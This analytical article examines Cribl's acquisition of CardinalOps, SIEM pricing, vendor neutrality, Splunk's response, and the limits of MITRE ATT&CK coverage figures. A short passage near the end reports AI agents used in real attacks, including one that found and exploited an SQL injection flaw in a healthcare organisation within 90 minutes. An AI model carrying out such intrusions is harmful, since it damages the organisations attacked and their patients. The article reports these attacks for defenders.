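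All these figures come from customers' own accounts, and most measure volume rather than money. Customers for whom the pipeline worked are also more likely to stay and talk about it. PeerSpot's *Cribl vs Splunk comparison*, updated in July 2025, reports that Cribl is cheaper than Splunk but that not every user sees a clear return. Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of Cribl's savings. The evidence shows that some customers save a lot, but not how much a typical customer saves after paying Cribl.

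### Paying for protection or for volume

Mumcuoglu promised in the July release that he and Cribl would build an alternative to the SIEM in which customers "pay for better protection, not more data volume". But Cribl itself charges by volume, as TechTarget reported the same week. Sharp replied that customers would get "double the data for the dollar". He also quoted "Your margin is my opportunity", a saying he attributed to Amazon founder Jeff Bezos.

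Sharp was offering a lower price per GB, which is useful but differs from what Mumcuoglu promised. If a company's data grows by 25 per cent a year, halving the price per GB keeps its bill below the old level for only about three years.

Volume pricing also affects which recommendations benefit Cribl. According to its billing guide, Cribl charges for data coming into Stream but not for sending it on. Its Stream revenue is the same whether a log goes to an expensive SIEM or to cheap storage, so it has less reason than a volume-priced SIEM vendor to discourage customers from moving logs to cheaper storage. But Cribl earns more when a customer follows a recommendation from CardinalOps's software to collect a new source, and less when a customer stops collecting one. Buyers may want to check how often the software recommends dropping a source.

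Mumcuoglu was describing a product that the companies had yet to build, so the July prices didn't break his promise. On 29 September, Cribl introduced Cribl Detect, which it calls "a new way to SIEM". By November, its price page, *Flexibl pricing to meet your needs*, listed Detect without a price, while Stream and Edge still cost more as customers sent in more data. Charging for protection would also require Cribl and its customers to agree on how to measure it. Coverage is the obvious measure, but Cribl's own software would then calculate the figure used to bill customers.

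## The case for keeping an established SIEM, with or without Cribl beside it

A company could accept much of Cribl's argument about cost and broken rules and still keep its SIEM. Sean Sosnowski, the analyst who saw a good fit between CardinalOps and Cribl's pipeline, told TechTarget in July that in the near term Cribl was more likely to act as "a vendor-neutral layer", helping companies decide which telemetry matters, where to send it and how it supports coverage in the tools they already use. He thought established SIEMs still had the stronger tools for analysts.

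Sosnowski wrote this about eleven weeks before the launch of Cribl Detect, so "near-term" may have been short. But his view doesn't depend on whether Cribl has a SIEM to sell. The savings in the earlier cost example came from diverting 4 TB a day while the SIEM stayed in place, and CardinalOps repairs rules inside the customer's SIEM. Most of what Cribl could offer in July therefore didn't require customers to replace their SIEM.

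On its sales page *Modernize your SOC for the AI era*, Cribl still offers to put a neutral layer in front of a customer's SIEM "without ripping out your existing stack". On the same page, it also invites companies that are replacing their SIEM to consider its approach.

Cribl says that Gartner, a research firm whose rankings many large buyers consult, named it a leader in pipelines in November. Gartner's 2026 SIEM leaders included Splunk and Cribl's partner Exabeam (2026). Cribl Detect was less than two months old by then, so its absence from Cribl's announcement is weak evidence about its quality, though a cautious buyer would still notice the absence.

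### Can Cribl stay neutral?

Sosnowski's arrangement works only if customers trust Cribl, which now competes with many of the companies it sends data to. CrowdStrike, a partner since 2021, says it built CrowdStream, a data-routing feature that runs on Cribl's technology, into its own SIEM. Palo Alto Networks' *Flexible Security Data Management with Cortex XSIAM & Cribl* (2025) describes how Cribl feeds other vendors' data into Palo Alto's security operations platform. Exabeam advertised an easier move to its own platform as a benefit of working with Cribl, and Securonix, another SIEM vendor, joined the partner programme, according to Cribl.

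These partners had good reason to like Cribl, because a pipeline can send a second copy of a customer's data to a new SIEM for a trial without disturbing the old one. That makes it easier to leave Splunk, and as long as Cribl had no SIEM of its own, it had little stake in where the customer went next.

The overlap is most direct with Anvilogic, which also sells detection engineering. In a joint campaign with Cribl, Anvilogic (2024) recommended Cribl for the pipeline, a data lake for storage and Anvilogic for detection. Its example was an unnamed financial services firm that produced more than a terabyte of Windows logs a day. The firm had first used Anvilogic with Splunk to improve its ATT&CK coverage, which is much the same job CardinalOps does.

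To save money, the firm then used Cribl to send a copy of the Windows logs to a cheaper data lake while Splunk kept receiving them. The firm ran Anvilogic's ready-made rules on the copy, checked the results, and completed the move with a configuration change. Anvilogic reports savings of more than 80 per cent on the work that moved, but the percentage saved on the firm's whole Splunk bill could be much smaller. Anvilogic also offers an AI-assisted tool for building rules. Cribl had recommended Anvilogic, its partner, for this work two years before it bought CardinalOps, an Anvilogic competitor.

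A partner might worry about what Cribl can learn from its pipeline. When CrowdStrike announced CrowdStream for its SIEM, it reported that the SIEM was among the fastest-growing destinations for data from Cribl Stream customers, with growth of 260 per cent in 2024. The figure came from telemetry about those customers' use of Stream. Cribl had no SIEM to sell then, so the statistic was harmless. Now a Cribl salesperson could, in principle, use similar records to find customers who are outgrowing a rival's licence. There is no public evidence that Cribl has done this, and its contracts may forbid it.

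Customers have more reason to worry about biased advice. Suppose CardinalOps's software finds that a customer has good logs for technique 5 in Splunk but no rule. It could recommend adding a Splunk rule, or sending the logs to Cribl's storage and running the rule in Cribl Detect. The second option might be cheaper, but Cribl would also earn more from it. Cribl might also neglect its support for other SIEMs. The purchase brought it some 20 security engineers, according to TechTarget, and working on Cribl's own SIEM would leave them less time to keep up with changes to Splunk's and Microsoft's.

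CardinalOps also needs access to rival vendors' APIs to read and change rules, and a vendor that saw Cribl as a threat could restrict that access or charge for it. Splunk has already sued Cribl over its software, though on different grounds.

The day after the deal, Cribl wrote that it "remains platform first, open, federated, and vendor agnostic". In August, Sharp promised to "keep the data open, run the security capabilities on top", according to Cribl. These promises are about where data can go, so Cribl can keep them and still want customers to choose its own SIEM. Cribl's standard company description has changed accordingly. The version in its Radiant Security announcement mentioned a "vendor-agnostic platform". The newer version beneath it on the same page drops that phrase and lists "its own SIEM", though it still promises that customers can "route data anywhere".

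Cribl has good commercial reasons to keep its connections open. It earns the same fee from Stream wherever the data goes, and customers who suspected favouritism could buy a different pipeline. Its partners have also started to compete with it. In March 2026, four months before the CardinalOps announcement, CrowdStrike (2026) unveiled its own data pipelines, called Falcon Onum, along with federated search. It also announced then that its SIEM would take in data from Microsoft's competing EDR product, so security vendors are evidently used to working with their rivals.

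No partner has publicly broken with Cribl since the purchase. Cribl announced no new or ended partnerships in its press releases from 14 July to 17 November, and CrowdStrike's *Cribl Data Connector* was still available in its marketplace in August. But that was before Cribl Detect, which gave partners a much stronger reason to reconsider. Companies also rarely issue a press release when a partnership weakens. Customers might first notice that a connector takes months to support a new log format, or that the two sales teams no longer turn up together.

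### Splunk's answer

Customers who don't trust Cribl to stay neutral could do without it and wait for their SIEM vendor to offer similar features. Splunk pitched this option at its annual conference in Denver in September 2026. Cisco has owned Splunk since buying it for $28 billion in March 2024 (Whiting, 2026, *5 Key Takeaways From Splunk .Conf26*).

The main product was Cisco Data Fabric, which lets Splunk search data in cloud storage, data lakes and other companies' data platforms without copying it all into Splunk first. It also processes data as it arrives. Gillin (2026) reports in *Splunk rebuilds its platform around agents* that the product is meant to address longstanding complaints about the cost of putting large volumes of data into Splunk. Mangesh Pimpalkhare, who runs the Splunk platform, told Gillin that duplicating data and the processing it needs "is what drives up costs".

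Cribl has made almost the same argument against Splunk for years. If Splunk's version works at a reasonable price, a Splunk customer has less reason to add Cribl, let alone replace Splunk. But Gillin's article gives no price, and searching outside data could be expensive if rules query it every few minutes. Customers would need a quote based on their own searches to know whether they would save money.

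Splunk is also adding AI agents that build detections, triage alerts, analyse malware and automate responses, according to Regalado in *Defending at Machine Speed*. The detection-building agents overlap with CardinalOps, and the triage agents overlap with the technology Cribl bought from Radiant Security. Splunk's Detection Studio, which came out of its purchase of SnapAttack, also competes with CardinalOps. It is supposed to give detection engineers a clearer view of their rules and a record of changes.

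Buyers should check which of these features they can use today, because choosing between Splunk and Cribl in autumn 2026 partly means comparing the two companies' plans. Forrester's *Splunk .conf25* observed that, apart from a new version of the SIEM, few of the security features Splunk showed at its 2025 conference were generally available. Detection Studio was due in January 2026. Cisco Data Fabric first appeared at the same conference, according to Whiting. LeMagIT's *Splunk .conf26* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI "staff" would arrive with the next version of the SIEM.

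Splunk also published a blog post called *7 Reasons to Question the Agentic SOC Rip-and-Replace Pitch*. "Rip and replace" means removing a whole system and installing another. "Your SOC did not become obsolete overnight," Splunk wrote, advising readers to ask vendors to prove what needs to change. Splunk has an interest in this advice because it earns licence fees from customers who stay. The advice is still good, and customers should ask Splunk for the same proof about its own agents.

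The objection applies less to Cribl than to vendors that want customers to move everything at once, since Cribl lets customers move one log source at a time. Palo Alto Networks, which sells a full security operations platform, takes a different position from Splunk. Its *Building an Agentic SOC* (2026) calls AI SOC overlays (AI tools that sit on top of existing systems) "a Band-Aid on a Bigger Problem", but accepts that customers can reasonably ask whether they have to move everything and start over. Each vendor's advice fits what it sells, so buyers can't learn much from how many vendors take each side.

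Moving to a new SIEM carries a real risk, regardless of who points it out. UnderDefense (2026), a security company, argues that what customers mainly lose in a migration is their tuning. In the earlier PowerShell example, the team could add an exception for the installation tool behind most of the alerts. If the old SIEM keeps that exception in a separate list, someone could translate the rule perfectly but leave the exception behind, and the new SIEM would raise all the false alarms again. A mature SIEM may contain hundreds of such exceptions, some written by people who have since left.

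AI has made part of this work easier. Wang and colleagues' system could accurately translate simple rules between query languages, but translating a rule doesn't reveal why somebody added an exception to it. UnderDefense suggests asking who is accountable for "detection parity", meaning that the new system catches what the old one did. This is more useful than asking whether the vendor can do the migration, because every vendor will say it can.

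A company with a well-tuned SIEM it can afford seems better off keeping it, at least until Cribl can show comparable results. The argument is weaker for a company that already leaves out important logs because it can't afford to store them in its SIEM. That company has gaps now, and it could put Cribl's pipeline in front of Splunk while it waits for Splunk's new features.

### Building tools in-house

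Sharp expects the interface analysts use, one of the established SIEMs' main advantages, to matter less. He told TechTarget that customers will want somewhere to put "petabytes of telemetry data" but won't necessarily want "the user experience a vendor designed for them". They would bring their own AI agents and build their own interfaces over the shared data. Chris DePuy, a 650 Group analyst quoted in Cribl's 3 August release, described the SIEM in this arrangement as "one app among others".

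Michelle Abraham, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told TechTarget that other new security vendors had tried a "Bring Your Own" approach. She said it often works for early adopters with the skills to build things in-house, but many organisations can't keep the tools they build better than those they could buy, and are disappointed when they compare the two after two years. She based this on her own experience and gave no figures for how often it happens.

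Suppose a security team builds an agent for the password-guessing alert described earlier. The agent looks up where the login came from, checks the accountant's travel bookings, and locks the account if the two don't match. Six months later, the company changes its booking system, and someone has to update the agent, but the engineer who wrote it has left. A SIEM vendor can spread the cost of such upkeep over many customers, while a company that built its own agent pays for all of it.

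AI coding tools weaken Abraham's objection, because they can help update an agent as well as write it. Her experience probably comes mostly from a time when both jobs took far more human work. But somebody still has to notice that the agent needs updating. If it can no longer read travel bookings and treats every trip as approved, it will stop locking accounts but show no error, much like a broken detection rule. Abraham also pointed out that established SIEM vendors support AI agents as an interface, so a company can try Sharp's idea without leaving its SIEM.

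Sharp's view of what customers want is less one-sided than his comments to TechTarget suggest. On the day the deal was announced, he wrote on Cribl's blog that "customers buy solutions, not platforms". A month later Cribl bought Radiant's technology, which it plans to offer as a ready-made application. Cribl now sells both finished tools and the means to build them, which is sensible if, as seems likely, most security teams are too small to maintain much software of their own.

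### Using a general data platform

A company that wants to run its own agents on a shared data store may not need to buy that store from Cribl. Many companies already keep sales, customer and financial records in Snowflake or Databricks, two general-purpose data platforms, and could put their security logs there too. An analyst could then, for example, check a suspicious login against staff records in the same system. The company would also avoid adding another storage vendor.

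Both platforms bought companies in 2026 that bring them closer to Cribl's market. According to TechTarget, Snowflake bought Observe in January. Observe is an observability startup whose software uses telemetry to show whether computer systems are working properly. In June, Databricks bought Panther Labs, an AI SOC company that uses AI to sort and investigate security alerts.

Sharp answers that security teams don't want to run a database. "Our buyers don't have time to write ETL jobs," he told TechTarget. An ETL (extract, transform and load) job is a program that takes data from its source, converts it to the format a database expects and loads it. Someone also has to maintain the schema, which defines each table's columns. If a firewall update adds a field, an engineer may have to add a column and change the job before analysts can search the new field. Sharp says Cribl's buyers want the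 benefits of a data warehouse without this work.

Scott Schwartz, a software engineering manager at Siemens, describes a similar experience in a testimonial on Cribl's sales page. He says his data was in Amazon Security Lake, Amazon's storage service for security data, but he wasn't ready to set up Athena, the Amazon service for querying it. With Cribl, by his account, he was searching within five to ten minutes. Cribl chose the testimonial, and it covers searching rather than running hundreds of detection rules, but it supports Sharp's claim that setup work puts people off.

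The two purchases could make that claim less persuasive. Snowflake and Databricks now own companies that specialise in telemetry and security, and they can use that expertise to hide more of the database work from customers. Splunk's new federated search also covers both platforms, so a company could store bulky logs in Databricks while its analysts keep working in Splunk. Sharp's argument is strongest for a security team that would have to learn to run a data platform from scratch, and much weaker for a company that already pays for one and has data engineers who write ETL jobs every week.

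## Whether higher coverage figures mean better protection

Cribl argues that many of the rules a company needs are missing or don't work, whichever system it runs them in. The day after the deal, Cribl cited CardinalOps research which found that the average SIEM takes in enough data to cover about 90 per cent of ATT&CK techniques but has rules for only about 21 per cent, and that about 13 per cent of its rules are broken. These figures describe how companies have set up their SIEMs. CardinalOps didn't count how many attacks those SIEMs catch, so the figures don't show that four attacks in five would get past the average SIEM.

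### Where the figures come from

Cribl did not date the research, but its numbers match the fifth edition of CardinalOps's annual report on "SIEM detection risk", published in June 2025. The figures were therefore about a year old when Cribl used them, though that edition appears to be the latest. According to BetaNews, CardinalOps analysed more than 13,000 different detection rules and 2.5 million log sources from hundreds of SIEMs in everyday use.

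The second edition of CardinalOps' *The State of SIEM Detection Risk* (2022) uses anonymised configuration data pooled from SIEMs made by Splunk, Microsoft, IBM and Sumo Logic. This data is better than a questionnaire for finding broken rules, because a team that knew a rule was broken would probably have fixed it.

The obvious weakness is that CardinalOps measures the coverage gap and also sells a product to close it. About half of the 2022 edition's 27 pages promote that product. CardinalOps also decided which techniques each rule covered and how much data was enough to detect a technique, and both decisions affect the size of the gap.

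The organisations in the 2022 sample were multibillion-dollar multinationals in industries such as finance, manufacturing and pharmaceuticals. CardinalOps doesn't explain in the methodology section how it chose them. It needed access to their SIEMs, so many were probably customers or companies trying the product. That could bias the results either way. Companies that seek help with their detection rules may have worse rules than most, but they may also take detection more seriously, and CardinalOps would already have repaired some of its customers' rules. The sample also doesn't represent small firms, which may have no detection engineers.

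The earlier editions give a rough trend. The 2021 figure comes from Security Magazine, the 2023 figures from CardinalOps and Security Boulevard's *Enterprises Unprepared to Defend Against MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2023), and the 2024 figures from Alger's *Only 19% of MITRE ATT&CK tactics are covered by SIEMs* (2024).

| Edition | Rules analysed | Log sources | Coverage | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
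| 2021 | – | – | 16% | – |
| 2022 | Thousands | More than 14,000 | 20% | 15% |
| 2023 | More than 4,000 | Nearly 1 million | 24% | 12% |
| 2024 | 3,000 | 1.2 million | 19% | 18% |
| 2025 | More than 13,000 | 2.5 million | 21% | 13% |

Coverage has fluctuated around a fifth with no clear trend. In 2023 it was 24 per cent of 196 techniques, or about 47, according to eSecurity Planet's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 76 Percent of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*. A year later it was 38 of 201. Companies are unlikely to have deleted all their rules for nine techniques in a year, so the drop probably came from a change in the sample or in how CardinalOps labelled the rules. The fall in broken rules from 18 to 13 per cent in 2025 may also reflect a change in the sample, because CardinalOps analysed more than four times as many rules that year.

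### How much coverage do broken rules remove?

Suppose ATT&CK lists 200 techniques and a SIEM covers 42 of them, or 21 per cent, with one rule each. If 13 per cent of those rules are broken, five or six techniques lose their only rule, and working coverage falls to about 18 per cent.

In practice, many techniques have several rules. If each covered technique had two rules that broke independently, both would be broken for only 1.7 per cent of those techniques (0.13 × 0.13), and working coverage would be 20.6 per cent. But rules often break together. In the earlier example, a second PowerShell rule would probably have read the same renamed field, so it might not have helped.

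The loss could also be larger than three percentage points. Suppose the SIEM has 100 rules, 13 of them broken, for its 42 techniques. If each broken rule is the only one for its technique, working coverage falls to 29 techniques, or 14.5 per cent. CardinalOps may also have already left broken rules out of the 21 per cent, in which case there is nothing to subtract. Publishing the share of techniques with at least one working rule would settle both questions.

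*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed University of Illinois study presented at USENIX Security, examined 2,251 rules that three vendors supplied with their products in October 2022. The vendors were Carbon Black, which sells EDR software, and Splunk and Elastic, which sell SIEMs. In each product, 10 to 13 per cent of all ATT&CK techniques had exactly one rule. That is roughly a fifth to a quarter of the techniques the product covered.

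Customers' own SIEMs probably depend on single rules more often than that. In 2022 CardinalOps found that organisations had switched off 75 per cent of the rules that came with their SIEMs, because the rules were noisy or did not fit their logs and field names.

### Is 90 per cent a realistic target?

The three vendors' rules covered only 48 to 55 per cent of ATT&CK's techniques, even though the vendors had good reason to advertise high coverage. Virkud and colleagues found that 53 of the 191 techniques had no rule in any of the three products, and looked for reasons in MITRE's descriptions of those techniques.

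The known detection methods work poorly for 21 of the 53 techniques, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Others happen where the victim has no logs. For example, an attacker who learns about a company by reading its social media pages is using the ATT&CK technique "Gather Victim Org Information", but nothing unusual appears in the company's own records.

Together, the three products covered about 72 per cent of techniques, well below the 90 per cent that CardinalOps considers possible. The comparison is a little unfair to CardinalOps, because the study concentrated on attacks on laptops and servers, while SIEMs also collect cloud, network and identity logs. The public collection of Sigma rules, to which volunteers contribute, covered 79 per cent. Still, even when a log contains traces of an attack, it may be impossible to write a rule that analysts would leave switched on.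 The highest coverage achievable in practice is probably well below 90 per cent.

CardinalOps accepted part of this argument in 2022, when it left two techniques out of its list of the most common ones because it thought SIEMs were "ill-equipped" to handle them. One was credential dumping, in which an intruder copies stored passwords from a computer. But credential dumping was among the ten techniques with the most rules in the three products that Virkud and colleagues studied, so specialists don't agree on what a SIEM should detect.

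### One technique, many attacks

The PowerShell rule from the earlier example looks for the text `-EncodedCommand`. PowerShell also accepts shortened forms such as `-enc`, which the rule would miss. An attacker could also use another scripting language instead, which falls under the same ATT&CK technique, "Command and Scripting Interpreter". The SIEM would count as covering this technique whether it had the one PowerShell rule or fifty rules for different languages and tricks.

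Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, in which attackers use trusted Windows programs to run malicious code. A customer with one of those rules would get the same credit on a coverage chart as a customer with all 142. According to Virkud and colleagues, MITRE warns users in its guidelines not to treat ATT&CK as a checklist, and says that detecting one way of carrying out a technique isn't enough.

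Techniques also vary in how often attackers use them and how much harm they do. In the 2025 research, SIEMs covered four of the ten techniques most common in real attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*. That is about twice the overall rate, which suggests that companies have put more effort into common attacks. Six of the ten still had no rule, and a company would probably gain more from covering one of those than from covering several obscure ones.

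Counting techniques is also a poor way to judge attackers. Anthropic, which studies how people misuse its AI models for hacking, found that the highest-risk users differed from other users in the specific techniques they wanted rather than the number.

Some techniques are better to block than to detect. Requiring a second login step defeats most password guessing, while a detection rule only reports it. A ransomware alert that fires when files are being encrypted may arrive after much of the damage is done. A company that reliably blocks an attack might reasonably have no detection rule for it, but this would lower its coverage figure.

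A low coverage figure can also make a SIEM look worse than it is, because most intruders need several techniques. Suppose an attack uses ten techniques chosen at random, and the SIEM covers 21 per cent of all techniques with rules that always work. The chance that it misses all ten is 0.79¹⁰, or about 9 per cent. If the rules catch only half the variants of each technique, the chance rises to about 33 per cent. Real attackers don't choose at random, and an alert on the tenth step may be too late. Even so, missing 79 per cent of techniques is very different from missing 79 per cent of attacks. EDR software may also catch some of the attacks that the SIEM misses.

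### The labels are inconsistent

Virkud and colleagues found two nearly identical rules from Splunk and Elastic. Both look for suspicious use of `nslookup`, a program that looks up the network addresses of websites, though Splunk's also checks for one extra option. Splunk labelled its rule as detecting data theft, and Elastic labelled its rule as detecting communication with a machine that the attacker controls. A company that replaced one rule with the other would gain coverage of one of these behaviours on its chart and lose coverage of the other, even though what it could detect would barely change.

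The researchers also compared rules for 37 specific threats, such as a particular piece of malware, that at least two of the products addressed. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one. Some of this variety is reasonable, since the products may look for different stages of the same attack, and a MITRE employee told the researchers that it might be a good thing. The variety helps analysts understand an alert, but it makes coverage percentages hard to compare between companies or products. Language models' errors in assigning labels add to the problem.

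### When coverage becomes a target

A security chief might promise the board 40 per cent coverage by the end of the year and find the team at 35 per cent in December. The team could spend the month writing careful rules for the most dangerous gaps, or it could look for easier ways to raise the figure.

One broad Splunk rule detects PowerShell started by certain Windows components and carries six technique labels. A team that covered none of those six techniques could add three percentage points to its coverage by switching on this rule. About 15 per cent of the rules that Virkud and colleagues studied had more than one label.

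Another shortcut to higher coverage is to add rules that nobody will act on. When the researchers counted only rules that the vendors rated as high-risk, Splunk's coverage fell from 52 to 25 per cent and Elastic's from 48 to 26 per cent. Low-risk rules can give useful background for an investigation, but they count as much towards coverage as rules that need an analyst's immediate attention.

A cyber-risk assessment company told the researchers that its customers often treated 90% coverage as "90% secure". The researchers also noted that insurers may start using coverage when they set premiums. That would give companies a financial reason to inflate the figure.

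### How security teams use ATT&CK

For the 2023 survey that CardinalOps sponsored, SANS questioned people who worked directly with a SIEM or were responsible for one, and 85.6 per cent used ATT&CK to track coverage. According to a CardinalOps slide in the presentation that gives this figure, 63 per cent used an industry framework to measure coverage, and 86 per cent used ATT&CK "for this". If the 86 per cent is a share of the 63 per cent, only about 54 per cent of all respondents measured their coverage with ATT&CK.

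The survey also found that the most common way to test rules was to have an outside company check them every month or quarter. If those checks include staged attacks, they come much closer to testing protection than a coverage chart does, because a rule has to fire to pass.

A practitioner with almost 20 years' experience, writing for SANS, describes teams that map their rules to ATT&CK but have no systematic way to measure what "covered" means. Some teams write rules for logs that lack the necessary fields, and those rules could improve the coverage chart even though they can never fire.

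*The State of Detection Engineering Report 2026* (SANS and Anvilogic, 2026) is a more recent survey of 307 security practitioners. Anvilogic, which sponsored it, benefits from bad news about detection, as CardinalOps does. Only 18 per cent of respondents thought they were staying ahead of threats, although the report describes them as highly confident in their own processes. They traced 66 per cent of false positives to rules supplied by vendors, so a team that raises its coverage by switching on many ready-made rules could get more false positives. CardinalOps adapts its rules to each customer to avoid this, but a customer should still check how many false positives the new rules produce.

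The survey also found that 59 per cent of teams tracked their false positive rate but only 14 per cent made reducing it a priority. Software that repairs noisy rules could help reduce false positives even if coverage stays the same.

### What an imperfect map can still do

CardinalOps has a good reply to much of this criticism. In its 2022 report, it argued that a metric is useful if it reduces uncertainty "even if by just a little", quoting a review of a book by Douglas Hubbard, who writes about measurement. Before a company maps its rules, it may not know which techniques it has ignored. A rough list of them gives its engineers somewhere to start, and they can skip any that don't matter to them.

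Finding broken rules doesn't require ATT&CK, because a rule that needs a missing field can't fire, whatever its label. Similarly, an employee of the risk assessment company told Virkud and colleagues that it matters more to confirm that tools are configured and deployed correctly than to address every technique.

An engineer can also find and fix unused data without relying on coverage percentages. CardinalOps reported in 2022 that 75 per cent of organisations that sent identity logs, such as login records, to their SIEM had no rules that used them. If that is right, many large companies were paying to store evidence of password guessing without checking it automatically.

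Repairing an average detection rule will probably change very little, although some repairs could matter a lot. *Finding the Signal Through the Noise* (2022), by the Cyentia Institute and Securonix, examined more than 154,000 SIEM detection rules at a sample of Securonix customers. It found that 89.3 per cent had never fired, and only 0.8 per cent had produced an alert that somebody marked as concerning. Many of the rules that had never fired may work properly but detect only rare attacks, so this doesn't contradict CardinalOps's much lower figure for rules that cannot fire.

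Coverage is more useful for comparing a company with its own past than with other companies. If the labels and the version of ATT&CK stay the same, a sudden drop from 30 to 25 per cent probably means that something has broken or somebody has switched off some rules. A rise is harder to interpret, because either better rules or extra labels can produce one.

### AI-assisted attacks use known techniques

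Rules for known techniques would lose much of their value if attackers used AI to invent new ones. So far, most attackers don't seem to be doing this. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks carried out with AI (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers used software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. These attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new.

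In one case, an attacker asked an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database through a website, a decades-old method called SQL injection.

An AI agent that tries every way into a system generally makes detection easier, because it generates many log entries and so gives a working rule more chances to fire. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC found the attacks easy to detect but warned that this might change if future tools become stealthier.

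Broken rules matter more when attacks are fast. A team that checks its rules every week has a reasonable chance of finding a fault in time to catch a three-week attack, but if the attack takes 90 minutes, the rule has to be working when it begins and someone has to respond to the alert quickly. This strengthens the case for checking rules continuously, as CardinalOps does, but coverage figures don't measure how fast a rule runs or how long an analyst takes to respond.

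Other analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack. A rule that looks for the file name of a known hacking tool won't catch a new tool that does the same job, while a rule that looks for the behaviour might. Both rules could carry the same ATT&CK label, so a company could keep its coverage figure while its rules became less effective.

The NCSC mainly advised prevention. It thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and organisations should already have patched many of the weaknesses. For some companies, a month of patching would therefore do more good than a month of work on new detection rules.

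The November findings may not hold for long. On 1 December the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test had no deliberately planted flaw. Solving it is different from attacking a real company with a new technique, but the result makes it riskier to assume that attackers will use only techniques already in the catalogue.

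### How to test protection directly

A better test would be to stage attacks and count how many the SIEM detects. Testers could recruit a group of companies, attack each with several variants of common techniques, and record which attacks raised an alert, how quickly analysts responded and how many false alarms they handled. Half the companies, chosen at random, would then use CardinalOps for six months while the others carried on as before. The testers would then repeat the attacks with new variants, so no company could do better just by writing rules for the attacks already used.

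The comparison group matters because security teams change their rules all the time. If detection rose from 30 to 45 per cent at companies with the software and from 30 to 40 per cent at the others, the software would account for about five points of the 15-point rise.

The test would also need many attacks. If a company detected 12 out of 40 the first time and 18 out of 40 the second, the difference could easily be luck. The same improvement over 400 attacks, from 120 to 180, would be much more convincing, provided the attacks were not minor variations of the same few.

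The Hacker News' *Why SIEM Rules Fail and How to Fix Them* discusses results from 160 million simulated attacks. SIEMs detected only a small fraction of them, and about half of the rule failures came from problems with collecting logs. This supports Cribl's argument for managing data and rules together, though it doesn't show that Cribl's products fix the problem.

MITRE's evaluations of EDR products also use staged attacks, and *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results. Those evaluations test the products themselves, whereas a trial of CardinalOps would have to test what happens to a customer's rules after months of use.

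Cribl cited no such trial when it explained the purchase. The customer results in CardinalOps's 2023 presentation with SANS include coverage gains of 24 and 33 per cent and more than 475 new or repaired rules. Those numbers suggest that customers did a lot of work with the software but don't include the number of attacks caught before and after.

A prospective customer could run a smaller version of the test during a trial period by hiring an outside team to stage attacks before connecting CardinalOps and again three months later. The customer would not tell the vendor or its own detection engineers which attacks to expect. Without a comparison group, the customer could not be sure that the software caused any improvement, but it would know whether it was catching more attacks.

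## How much of a SIEM Cribl has built since July 2026

Cribl's statements in July 2026 about what it would gain from CardinalOps didn't quite agree. In its press release, Cribl promised "everything a SIEM does, on telemetry infrastructure customers already own". The same day, Sharp wrote for Cribl that CardinalOps "isn't 'the SIEM'", but that with it the company now had "a full end-to-end security solution". He told TechTarget that Cribl was giving customers "the same output as you are getting from a SIEM".

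TechTarget reported that Sharp and the press release both used a more cautious term, "SIEM-like", for the first integration. The release on Cribl's website doesn't contain that term, but the page ends with the newer company description, so Cribl seems to have edited it since July.

Most of these statements are consistent if CardinalOps was one part of a SIEM and Cribl planned to build or buy the rest. The "end-to-end" claim is the hardest to defend, because in July Cribl had little to offer an analyst after an alert arrived.

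Cribl was already close to having a SIEM, if the term is defined narrowly. Cribl Lake could store security data, and Cribl Search could run queries on a schedule, which is how many SIEMs run their rules. On 22 July, Cribl (2026) added automatic "jitter" to scheduled searches. Jitter usually means small variations in start times, which keep queries from all starting at once. A team with hundreds of detection rules would need this. However, most companies expect more from a SIEM than scheduled queries.

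### What the analysts found missing

Michelle Abraham of IDC told TechTarget that the most significant gaps were threat intelligence and threat-hunting workflows. Sean Sosnowski thought established SIEMs were also stronger in native analytics, investigation workflows, case management, detection content, and alert triage and response.

In the password-guessing example, threat intelligence might show that a known criminal group uses the network address behind the login. Native analytics might show that the accountant has never logged in at three in the morning before. Triage puts the alert ahead of forty less urgent ones, and case management records who is handling it and what they have found. Response locks the account. Detection content is the vendor's stock of ready-made rules, which may include the one that raised the alert.

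Of these, CardinalOps mainly brought detection content. Its database held thousands of rules, but CardinalOps had adapted them for other companies' SIEMs. They may be easier to move to Cribl because Cribl Search uses KQL, a query language that Microsoft created, and CardinalOps already supported Microsoft's SIEM. Someone would still have to check field names and any differences between Microsoft's and Cribl's versions of KQL.

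### Detecting threats while data is moving

On 3 August, less than three weeks after the CardinalOps announcement, Cribl announced detection engineering features that built on the startup's technology. CardinalOps's software already did much the same things, so what was new was mainly that Cribl was putting them on its platform. Cribl offered demonstrations at Black Hat, a security conference, but gave no price or release date.

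The same announcement included "stream-native detections", a newer idea for Cribl. These rules run inside Cribl Stream and check events in the pipeline, before any system stores them.

This works well when a single event is enough to justify an alert. One of Cribl's examples is a canary event, which comes from a decoy. A company might create an account called `backup_admin` that no employee has any reason to use. A login attempt on that account is suspicious whatever happened before or after it, so the pipeline can raise an alert without examining other events. It can also compare each network address with a list of known malicious ones.

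The password-guessing rule is harder to run this way. A single failed login isn't alarming, so the software has to count each account's failures over ten minutes and detect when there are more than twenty. A pipeline can keep a short-term count in memory, but a large pipeline usually splits its data among many machines. If 21 failed logins pass through five machines, each may process only about four, and none will reach the threshold unless the machines share their counts. A query over stored data can count all 21 together.

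Detecting slower attacks requires even more history. An intruder who tries one password a day would never trigger a rule that counts failed logins over ten minutes, and to catch one, a pipeline would have to keep a record of every account's failures for weeks. Stored data also lets a team test a new rule on last month's events before switching it on. In its August announcement, Cribl left these jobs to stored history.

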